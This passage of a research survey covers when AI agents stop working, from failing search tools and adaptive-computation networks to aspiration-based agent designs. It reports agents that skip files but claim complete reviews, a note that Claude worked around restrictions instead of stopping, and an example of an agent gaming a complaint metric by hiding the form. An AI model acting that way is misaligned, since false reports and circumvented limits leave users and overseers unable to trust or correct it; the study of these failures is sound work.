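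contrast = chance of answering when every result so far was useless − chance of answering when the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful

They averaged this over decisions made after three to six results. In simulations, the average was about zero for agents that followed the clock or the deadline, and +0.38 for an agent that answered after five useless results.

A negative contrast doesn't necessarily mean that an agent ignores useless results, because an agent that found something useful earlier has a good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from the effect of useless ones. For the three smallest models, with the original prompt, each further useless result lowered the chance of stopping to answer by 0.01 to 0.02.

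### What the prompts changed

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. Success is the average over the six patterns of failure.

| Change | Qwen3-8B: contrast | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-32B: contrast | Qwen3-32B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −0.06 | 44.8% | −0.07 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% | +0.01 | 51.7% |
| Budget in the prompt | −0.20 | 46.4% | 0.00 | 58.1% |
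| Stopping rule in the prompt | −0.18 | 43.9% | +0.08 | 52.6% |
| Budget and price per call in the prompt | −0.19 | 45.8% | +0.09 | 57.5% |
| Running count of useless results | −0.15 | 42.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Harness enforces the rule | +0.33 | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% |
| Budget in the prompt, and harness enforces the rule | +0.20 | 47.8% | +0.19 | 57.8% |

Allowing Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer from memory made little difference. Qwen3-8B began to answer early when allowed to, but it did so whatever the tool returned. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing a real result on 55 per cent of questions.

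The budget prompt gave the agent its limit of eight actions, the number it had left, and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the tool failed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered far more often with this prompt than without it, and Qwen2.5-7B slightly more often, but between 51 and 79 per cent of each model's answers came on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many calls to the failing tool with no gain in success.

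Waiting for a known deadline is reasonable when calls carry no penalty, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that deducted points for each call. A correct answer earned 1 point and each call lost 0.05, so a call had to raise the chance of a correct answer by at least five percentage points to make up for the penalty. Calls to a dead tool don't raise that chance at all. The three smallest models still answered mostly at the deadline, and only Qwen3-32B based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

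Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to the price by answering almost every question, whatever the tool had returned. Its success rose by 14.5 points, 5.3 more than with the harness rule. That might satisfy a developer who only wants more correct answers, but an agent that stops early regardless of the evidence will also do so on tasks where more searching would help.

Telling agents in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B sometimes followed the rule, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their judgments. In case the agents were losing count, the researchers also displayed the current count at every step and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The contrast stayed negative for all three models tested this way.

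Agents might also stay with a failing tool because they have no other way to get the evidence. In another test, they had a slower, costlier backup tool that always worked. The two Qwen3 models switched to it at the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17 per cent of questions. It answered 5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent when the main tool worked.

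### Letting the harness decide

The harness can apply the rule that the agents failed to follow. After each result, it prompts the model in a copy of the conversation to judge whether the result was useful. After five results in a row that were not useful, the harness removes the search and lookup actions, so the agent can only answer.

This raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models that lacked special search training and for Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents' stopping point also stayed the same when the budget doubled. The positive contrast is expected, because the harness enforces the behaviour that the contrast measures. The gain in success is better evidence that the rule is useful.

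Some of that gain comes from making the agent answer at all. As a control, the researchers replaced the agent's judgments with a random signal that marked results as useless about as often. For Qwen2.5-7B, the real judgments added 4.5 points over the original prompt but only 1.1 over the random signal, so most of the benefit came from stopping at all, regardless of when. For Qwen3-8B, they added 2.6 points over the original prompt and 2.1 over the random signal, so most of the benefit came from the timing.

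A simple check of how many words a result shared with the question worked about as well overall as the model's judgment, so the harness may not need that judgment. But the failing tool returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects, which are easy to spot. When the researchers used failures on the same topic as the question, the word check did worse than the model's judgments for all three models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the word check led to 14 per cent success, compared with 19 per cent for the model's judgments.

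Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. A version that uses less compute looks for phrases in the agent's reasoning that dismiss a result. Its success rate was within about one point of the original rule's for three of the four open models, but Qwen2.5-7B rarely wrote such phrases.

Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of five for tools that recover after at most three failures, and it does not suit every tool. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the rule forced an answer just before the recovery, and success fell by about 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. Setting the threshold well takes some knowledge of how the tool tends to fail, much as using a stopping rule that accounts for search costs requires knowing the distribution of offers.

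The scoring also favours a forced answer, because it penalises a wrong answer no more than a missing one. On a second task, checking whether factual claims were supported, a random guess was right half the time and the rule gained 12.9 to 20.1 points. An agent that guesses at a drug dose or a legal deadline can do harm, so in such cases the harness should also let the agent report that its search has failed.

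### Larger models and reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested most of the prompts only on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable model they tried, was the only one that stopped partly in response to the evidence without help. It scored +0.12 on a version of the contrast based on when the tool actually failed. It still used up its budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the harness rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its success rate from 40 to 51 per cent when the tool failed throughout, but the average gain across the six patterns was 2.2 points on 100 questions, which could be due to chance. One model isn't enough to show that the problem shrinks as models improve, but it shows that results from small models may not carry over to the best ones.

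Letting a model reason at length before each action did not solve the problem, because it replaced going on too long with stopping too soon. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions when the tool failed throughout, up from 11 per cent. But when the tool would recover after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47 per cent of questions. Search-R1 made both mistakes. With a failing tool, it answered after one or two searches on 27 per cent of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45 per cent.

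The failures were artificial, whereas real tools also return partial or outdated information. On-topic failures are closer to this. The models called those results useless somewhat less often, between 76 and 97 per cent of the time, and after five in a row they answered on 2 to 23 per cent of questions. The gap between judgment and action was smaller but still present. It appeared again on 300 new questions, for which the researchers had recorded their predictions in advance.

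### Searching for answers that don't exist

A search can also be futile because the question has no answer, even when the tool works perfectly. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests this with OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions. Half are unanswerable because they ask about the unknown (who won the 2030 World Cup), rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), or leave out something essential (whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the state). The other half are similar questions that have answers. A model does well if it answers those correctly and abstains on the rest.

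The study also introduces a measure of efficiency, Tokens Per Correctness, which divides the total cost of all questions by the number the model handles correctly. The cost of one question is:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

The weights roughly reflect typical prices. For example, a model that writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once for each question has a cost of 1,000 per question. If it answers two in three questions correctly, each correct result costs 1,500. If a second search adds 900 per question but produces no more correct results, the cost per correct result rises to 2,850.

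An agent can use more tokens per correct result without wasting them. If the second search raised the success rate from two-thirds to three-quarters, the number of tokens per correct result would still rise, to about 2,530. Each additional correct result would have taken 10,800 tokens, which might be too many for a trivia question and very few for a medical one. This measure doesn't account for the value of a correct result, so it isn't enough by itself to determine when an agent should have stopped.

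Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent. But the models correctly abstained on fewer unanswerable questions, 47.7 per cent compared with 54.7 without search, and the cost per correct result doubled, from 382 to 765. Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly, but most were already poor at abstaining without search.

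The clearest evidence of wasted effort comes from OpenAI's o4-mini. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches it was allowed from 0 to 19, its answers improved greatly with the first search and stopped improving at around seven, while its costs kept rising and it correctly abstained less and less often. Raising its reasoning setting from low to high had a similar effect. The cost per correct result nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy slipped from 60.4 to 60.0 per cent. Models without tools also reason too long on easy questions, but an agent that searches too long can pick up misleading material as well.

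### Losing hold of a target

Some jobs have no final answer and require restraint at every step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple simulations of such jobs. In one, the model harvests a renewable resource and must leave enough for it to grow back. In another, it must keep one quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature, and in a third it must do this with several quantities. In the last, it accumulates several goods, each of which adds less value the more of it there is. Each model ran each simulation ten times, for 100 steps each time.

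Balance matters in the last simulation because the goods have diminishing returns. If each of two goods is worth the square root of its amount, 50 units of each are worth about 14 in total, while 100 units of one and none of the other are worth only 10. A model that puts everything into one good loses value even though the amount of that good keeps rising.

The models understood the goals and often acted sensibly for many steps before they began to fail. They ignored targets they had been meeting, increased one quantity without limit while neglecting the others, or began repeating their own earlier moves. This happened while their context windows were still far from full. Both models largely succeeded at keeping a single quantity near a target and failed mainly when they had several goals. With the renewable resource, one model took too much, though without exhausting it, while the other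 let the resource build up and then took too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models come to resemble runaway optimizers, systems that pursue a single measure without limit. This resemblance doesn't show that the models were maximizing anything. A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, so one that has raised a quantity ten times in a row may raise it again for that reason alone. The models' repetitive moves fit this explanation well. Under either explanation, a model that behaves well for the first 20 steps of a long task may still behave badly in the next 80.

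### Stopping before the job is done

Agents also stop too soon, and their reports often hide it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five jobs that each required reviewing a set of files. The jobs were planning a software team's next round of work, checking mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security problems, reviewing a cloud configuration and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each job's files fit within every model's context window, so the agents could have read them all.

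The test, called OverclaimBench, uses each run's log of tool calls and results to determine which files the agent opened. The standard is lenient, since a file counts as opened if the agent saw a single line that appears in no other file. Another model then compares the agent's final report with the list of files the agent did and didn't open. The researchers also planted defects in the files, which let them check whether skipping files mattered.

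The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. The table shows how they reported this and how many of the planted defects they missed.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

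Every model did this often. Claude Fable 5 opened all the files most often, in 47 per cent of its runs. When models left files unopened, their reports were misleading in 59 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 96 per cent (GPT-5.6-luna) of those runs.

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. These misses depended on what the agent had read, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported 83 per cent of defects when they had seen all the lines that revealed them, and less than 2 per cent otherwise.

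This early stopping isn't satisficing in Simon's sense, because the user's standard was a review of every file and the agents stopped before meeting it. Simon proposed lowering the aspiration level when a search fails, but nothing had failed here, and most of the agents that fell short did not disclose it. An agent deciding whether to release the payments service could have a good reason to stop at the first fatal defect, but it would then need to tell the user that it had stopped there and left the other files unread.

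An agent may have been satisficing by a lower standard of its own, such as producing a report that looks complete, and training could teach it that standard. If a grader sees only the final report, the agent gains little by reading the remaining files and may lower its score by admitting that it hasn't read them. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

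The two-thirds figure applies only to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

### From judgment to action

Only Zhang and colleagues recorded judgments and actions separately, so only their study shows directly that an agent can judge its progress correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. In the other studies, poor judgment could explain more of the failures. On OverSearchQA, models abstained on only about half of the unanswerable questions even without a search tool, so they may often have failed to recognize that a question had no answer. The models in BioBlue understood their goals, but nobody asked them at each step whether they were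 still meeting those goals. The agents in OverclaimBench had a record in their context of the files they had opened, but the researchers deliberately make no assumption about whether the agents noticed the gap.

An agent can also ignore a clear signal from outside. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

A developer can't rely on an agent's own account of whether it has finished. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to divide the work among helper agents, the models opened every file more often, but 83 to 100 per cent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

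The log of tool calls is better evidence. A harness could compare it with the list of assigned files and send the agent back to work if it hadn't opened them all. This would enforce the part of the user's standard that is easy to check, but an agent could pass by opening each file and reading only a little of it. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

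## Stopping rules learned inside the model

A harness can stop an agent from outside, but researchers have also built networks that learn when to stop computing. Most of these networks learn how long to work on a single token or answer, which is a much smaller decision than when to end a task. They are still useful to study because the stopping rule is a known part of the network that researchers can measure and change.

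### Adaptive Computation Time

An ordinary neural network does the same amount of computation on every input of a given size, however hard the input is. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a way to vary that amount. A recurrent network keeps an internal state and can update it repeatedly with the same weights. Graves added a halting unit that produces a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network adds up these numbers and stops once the sum reaches 0.99. The threshold is slightly below 1 so that the network can stop after a single update.

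The network's answer is a weighted average of its outputs at each step. Each step's weight is its halting value, except that the last step gets whatever weight brings the total to 1. For a yes-or-no question, for example, the network might output a probability of "yes" at each step, and its answer would be the weighted average of those probabilities.

| Step | Halting value | Running sum | Weight | Output |
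|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The network stops after the third step, and its answer is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.70.

A network trained only for accuracy would compute for as long as it could, so Graves added a price for computing:

total loss = prediction error + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost is the number of steps plus the weight of the last step, or 3.3 in this example. It includes the last weight because training can reduce that weight gradually, while the number of steps changes only by whole numbers.

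If the second halting value were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the network would stop after two steps, with an answer of 0.64 and a ponder cost of 2.8. If the right answer is "yes", a standard measure of prediction error (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) rises from 0.36 to 0.45. The 0.5 reduction in ponder cost outweighs this increase only if τ is above about 0.18. If τ is lower, the third step is worth taking.

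Graves chose τ by hand and found that the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to it. In one test, the network had to determine whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks without the halting unit were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the halting unit and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 per cent.

The definition of the penalty also mattered. In one variant, Graves penalized the expected number of steps, which counts each step in proportion to its halting probability. The networks learned to keep this penalty low while still using many steps. They put nearly all the probability on the first step, kept computing, and made the numbers in the final state so large that this state dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

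### PonderNet

In *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021), the halting value λ is the probability of stopping at a step if the network has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at step *n* is therefore:

p(*n*) = λ(*n*) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(*n* − 1))

With the halting values from the earlier example, the network stops at the first step with probability 0.2, at the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at the third with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, leaving a probability of 0.16 for later steps. When the trained network runs, it stops at random with that step's probability λ at each step it reaches, and its answer is the output of the step where it stops.

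The training loss is the prediction error averaged over the possible stopping points, plus a penalty for departing from a chosen distribution of stopping times. For example, a distribution with a 0.2 chance of stopping at each step averages five steps. Unlike Graves's ponder cost, this penalty can also discourage stopping too early.

PonderNet adapted well on the odd-or-even task. When the chosen distribution averaged ten steps, the network settled on about three. Banino and colleagues also trained it on lists with up to 48 relevant numbers and tested it on lists with 49 to 96. On the longer lists, PonderNet increased its computation to about five steps and was almost always right, while Graves's method did no better than chance. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet took 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for a similar network that used Graves's method.

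The method can also fail to adapt. In experiments on binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that models trained this way often ended up stopping at nearly the same point every time. Training the halting decision by reinforcement learning was more stable.

### Looped language models

A looped language model passes each token through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a model that uses up to four loops. After each loop, a small part of the network called a gate outputs a probability of stopping, as in PonderNet. The model stops looping on a token when the accumulated probability crosses a threshold, which the operator can change without retraining.

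After training the language model, Zhu and colleagues froze it and trained the gate on whether each extra loop had helped:

target probability of continuing = σ(50 × (reduction in prediction error − 0.005))

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This is close to the one-step value of computation, where a loop must bring an improvement of more than 0.005 to be worth running. A reduction of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, but a loop that brings no improvement still gives 0.44. The gate can therefore learn to continue with confidence, but it learns only a weak preference for stopping.

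On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Ouro scored about 66 per cent with an average of 2.5 loops, and 67.35 per cent with all four. A much simpler rule, which stops when the internal state has almost stopped changing, came within one or two points of the trained gate. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) likewise found that simple measures of confidence often matched or beat learned gates.

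It is also unclear how much Ouro's gate responds to difficulty. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that most tokens stop after two or three loops, usually at a similar depth to their neighbours. But *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) finds that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, variable depth gave higher accuracy than fixed depth at every average number of loops. The gate therefore seems to detect something useful, though a simpler signal might work as well.

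Learning to stop early doesn't always save computation. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026), Apple researchers trained models that could use up to eight loops. With one common kind of training, the halting part predicted fewer than four loops per token on average, but tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. This happened because a token stopped only when its accumulated probability of stopping reached 90 per cent. A token with a predicted average of 3.7 loops can still have an 18 per cent probability of stopping on the eighth. Its total is then only 82 per cent after seven loops, so it runs all eight.

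A different training loss, combined with a strong penalty favouring early stops, reduced the actual average to 2.8 loops in a model with 370 million parameters. However, hardware usually processes many sequences together, and each batch has to wait for its slowest token. With 32 sequences at a time, the same model needed 4.4 loops, and Wu and colleagues found that this removed most of its advantage over a model without a halting part.

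### Recursive models for puzzles

Recursive models are small networks that repeatedly revise a whole answer, such as a completed Sudoku grid. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the halting part of the network estimates the value of stopping and of continuing. The reward for stopping is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and continuing has no reward of its own. Extra steps carry no penalty, so training does not favor saving steps at the expense of a lower chance of being right.

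*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this in the Tiny Recursive Model, whose halting part only estimates whether the current answer is right. During training, the model moves on to another puzzle once this estimate exceeds 50 per cent. According to the paper, the earlier model also stopped early only in training, where it averaged fewer than two steps on a set of hard Sudokus. In tests it always ran all 16 steps. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) and *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) also turned off halting for their main tests. High scores in such tests are not evidence that the models stop at the right time.

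Even 16 steps can be too few for a model to solve a hard puzzle. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the Tiny Recursive Model for 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudokus. The share solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 per cent in one version and from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent in the other. The first version solved 875 puzzles. It kept the right answer to 859 of them once it had found it, and lost the answer to the other 16 only temporarily. Stopping late wasted computation on these puzzles, but stopping early often left them unsolved.

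Extra computation can reduce a model's accuracy. The larger Ouro reasoning model scored 50.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school maths competition, with the four loops it was trained to use, but only 24.3 per cent with eight.

The model's internal state gives some indication of whether a puzzle is finished. In the first version of the Sudoku model, Krishna and colleagues found that at step 16 one part of the state typically changed by 2.5 per cent per step if the model had already solved the puzzle, and by 76 per cent if it solved the puzzle later. A program could stop the model when the state settles, but it would also need a limit on computation, because the state kept changing on puzzles the model never solved. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found that slow oscillations can also delay settling in related models. Suppressing an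 oscillation near the solution made the state settle sooner without changing the answer, but suppressing it earlier made the answers worse.

### Reasoning models that write too much or too little

Most reasoning models do their extra computation by writing text before they answer. Their stopping rule is in the weights, which determine when the model stops reasoning and starts to answer.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of overthinking. Verbose overthinking adds text after the model has reasoned enough to get the right answer, and harmful overthinking leads the model away from that answer. To tell them apart, the study checked models' answers at successive points in their reasoning. Models often moved from an early right answer to a wrong final one, mainly through logical and visual mistakes rather than arithmetic ones. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning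 Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found substantial overthinking in all six models it tested on maths, science and coding. The amount varied between runs of the same model on the same question, so even a reasoning limit set for each question would sometimes be wrong.

Models can also underthink, meaning they abandon a line of reasoning too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which models used 225 per cent more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between lines of thought 418 per cent more often. A model can therefore give up on each idea too soon and still write too much. Cutting its reasoning short would save tokens but wouldn't teach it to finish a promising argument.

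The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models write too much about simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. Hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the link between the two is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm than it may seem. *Thinking Past the Answer* largely avoids this problem by comparing a model's earlier and later answers to the same question.

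### Detecting a right answer

A model could avoid some overthinking if it could recognize when it had reached a right answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked inside six open reasoning models for information about whether their answers were right. They split each model's reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used another model to extract the answer from each part and compare it with the known solution. They then trained a probe, a very small network, to predict whether an answer was right from the reasoning model's internal state at that point.

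The probes worked fairly well. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, a probe scored the right one higher roughly 70 per cent of the time or more on every set of questions, and over 90 per cent of the time for one of the larger models on AIME problems. The probability a probe gave was usually within about ten percentage points of how often such answers were right. For one model, a probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it.

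Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the reasoning as soon as an answer's score crossed a threshold. This reduced token use by up to 24 per cent without reducing accuracy. They conclude that the models contain information about correctness but don't use it efficiently, much as some agents keep using a search tool after judging its results useless. The result shows that an outside program can use this information, but not that the model could have acted on it without further training.

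Recursive models can stop on a similar signal. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026) ran several attempts at each puzzle in parallel and stopped when the halting part scored one of them at least 0.90. On Sudoku, this solved 97.4 per cent of the puzzles with 14.4 per cent of the maximum steps. The time a model takes can also indicate how reliable its answer is. In *Speed is Confidence* (2026), accuracy was 99.2 per cent on puzzles where at least one of 12 parallel attempts stopped immediately, and 78 per cent on those that took eight or more steps.

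### Length limits and token prices

Developers can also train a model to control the length of its reasoning. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for right answers and for keeping to a length stated in the prompt. The user can then choose shorter reasoning, which uses less compute, or longer reasoning, which is more accurate. The training also improved short reasoning. An L1 model with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, when both reasoned at the same length.

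The Korean company Naver used this method for a commercial model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver added the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens" to each training question, with N ranging from 1,024 to 16,384. It first rewarded the model for matching the stated length, and then for finishing sooner where it could. Other commercial models offer coarser settings, such as low and high effort on OpenAI's o4-mini.

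A price on tokens leaves the length to the model. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to written reasoning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the reward used in training:

reward = ln(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − ln(probability without it) − γ × number of tokens

Suppose the penalty γ is 0.001 per token. If a model would answer correctly with probability 0.9 without reasoning, even perfect reasoning can raise the first part of the reward by only 0.105, and the penalty cancels that gain at 105 tokens. If the initial probability is 0.05, reasoning that makes the answer certain can run to about 3,000 tokens before the penalty cancels the gain. *Monitor-Generate-Verify* reports that models trained this way write less on easier problems and more on harder ones.

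Because the reward is based on the logarithm of the probability of a right answer, raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, even though the model would still almost always be wrong at 0.01. Calculating the reward also requires the right answer, which is known only in training. Once deployed, the model has to rely on what it learned about which questions deserve more thought, and this may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

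### When the confidence signal is wrong

A rule that stops the model when its estimated confidence reaches 0.9 works well only if that estimate is accurate. If the estimate is too high, the model can stop with a wrong answer. If it is too low, the model can continue after finding a right answer, which wastes tokens and may lead it to switch to a wrong one.

The probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* were less reliable on unfamiliar questions. For one model, the scores from a probe trained and tested on AIME problems differed from actual accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. For probes trained on two easier sets of maths problems, the gaps on AIME were 25 and 28 points. If such a probe were overconfident by 25 points, about 35 per cent of the answers accepted at a score of 0.9 would be wrong, and the scores alone would not reveal this.

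*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in Ouro. Pagadala trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer would stay the same in later loops, and set its thresholds to keep the loss of accuracy within one percentage point. On Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations that Pagadala had not used in training, the probe stopped early on most questions and accuracy fell by 3.26 points. Ouro's own gate stayed within the one-point limit. Predicting stability has another weakness, because a wrong answer can also be stable.

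The choice of threshold can change which method looks better. Pagadala's probe saved more computation than Ouro's gate when the thresholds had to meet a strict test on the development data, but less when the test was looser. A developer comparing stopping methods therefore also has to compare how their thresholds are set.

Checking repeatedly makes errors more likely. If a model produces five wrong answers in a row, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing the threshold, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one passes and ends the search. A probe that seems accurate on single answers may therefore perform much worse as a stopping rule, especially on hard questions, where a model produces many wrong answers before a right one.

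### Whether any of this is satisficing

Graves's networks show that a system trained to optimize a single number can learn to stop on its own. But satisficing also requires a standard for judging whether the result is good enough.

Graves's network, Ouro's gate and the metareasoning reward all weigh improvement against effort, without using the user's standard for a good enough answer. A low penalty on steps can therefore keep a model working on an answer that is already good enough, and a high penalty can make it stop at a poor one. A length limit does come from the user, but it is a standard for effort only, so a model can meet a limit of 1,024 tokens and still give a poor answer.

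A confidence threshold comes closer to satisficing. A program that examines a model's answers in order, accepts the first that scores at least 0.9 and then stops the reasoning follows Simon's procedure, with 0.9 as the aspiration level. It is reasonable to call this satisficing on a maths problem, where the user mainly wants a right answer. The operator can also raise the threshold for an important calculation and lower it for a rough estimate.

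The threshold is less useful when the user's standard is not correctness. A summary has no single right answer for a probe to predict. A web page may work but take three seconds to load when the user asked for two, and a probe trained on maths answers doesn't measure loading time. An agent could measure it directly, but that would help only if its stopping rule used the measurement.

L1 shows that a model can learn to follow a stopping condition written in the prompt, which suggests one way to train such a rule. Developers could replace the length given in the prompt with a standard for the result, vary that standard between training tasks, and reward the model for stopping at the first result that meets it. They would need a reliable way to check each result against its standard.

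## Agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum

An agent can stop at a good enough result only if something scores its results, and most scores only approximate what people want. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to improve a product and judges the agent by the number of weekly complaints, currently 100. Fixing the worst bugs would reduce complaints to 40, but hiding the complaint form would reduce them to 0, so an agent that minimizes complaints would hide the form.

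This is an example of Goodhart's law. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, states the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Fewer complaints usually mean a better product, but not once the agent is trying to lower the number of complaints itself.

Maximizing makes the problem worse because it favours options whose scores overstate how well they serve the real goal. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, and the score is a fair guide to all but one, which ranks first because it exploits a flaw in the score. A maximizer would always pick that plan, while someone choosing at random would pick it once in 10,000 times. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings even if doing so causes a crash.

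A target removes some of this pressure. If the company asks for at most 40 complaints, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer hiding the form, although it still might hide it, since 0 complaints also meets the target. If the company asks for between 30 and 50, hiding the form from everyone fails, but hiding it from 60 per cent of customers would bring complaints down to 40 and meet the target. A target discourages extreme actions but doesn't fix the flaws in the measure, and Goodhart's law as worded above applies to targets too.

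### Goals as ranges

The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, proposes giving powerful AI systems goals in the form of ranges, which it calls aspirations. A system that manages the climate, for example, would have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output, instead of maximizing some function of the two. An aspiration can have an upper limit, whereas Simon's aspiration level is only a minimum. It can also apply to things people don't necessarily want more of, such as a client's weight or the position of a robot's thumb.

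SatisfIA distinguishes aiming for a target from satisficing. On its account, a satisficer still has a score in which more is better, but can stop before reaching the maximum. It would therefore also accept a plan that scores the maximum, along with any side effects.

The project also separates the agent's knowledge from its way of deciding. A world model predicts the results of each action, and a decision algorithm uses these predictions to choose actions that fulfil the aspiration. The researchers write the decision algorithm by hand, because one that emerged from training might maximize something. In a language-model agent, the same weights usually produce both the predictions and the decisions, so it is hard to prove anything about how the agent decides. SatisfIA's researchers can prove things about their algorithms, but only if they assume the world model is accurate.

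### Hitting one target on average

The simplest version has a single quantity, and the agent has to make its expected value equal a target. Suppose one action is worth 10, another is worth 2, and the target is 4. The agent takes the first action with this probability:

probability = (target − lower value) / (higher value − lower value) = (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25

The average is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, but no single run gives 4. This hardly matters for a weekly task whose results average out over the year, but it matters a great deal for a task the agent does once.

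Over many steps, the agent could use the same formula to choose randomly between a policy that maximizes the quantity and one that minimizes it. *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a post from the project, calls this catastrophic for safety. If asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, such an agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature matches the target.

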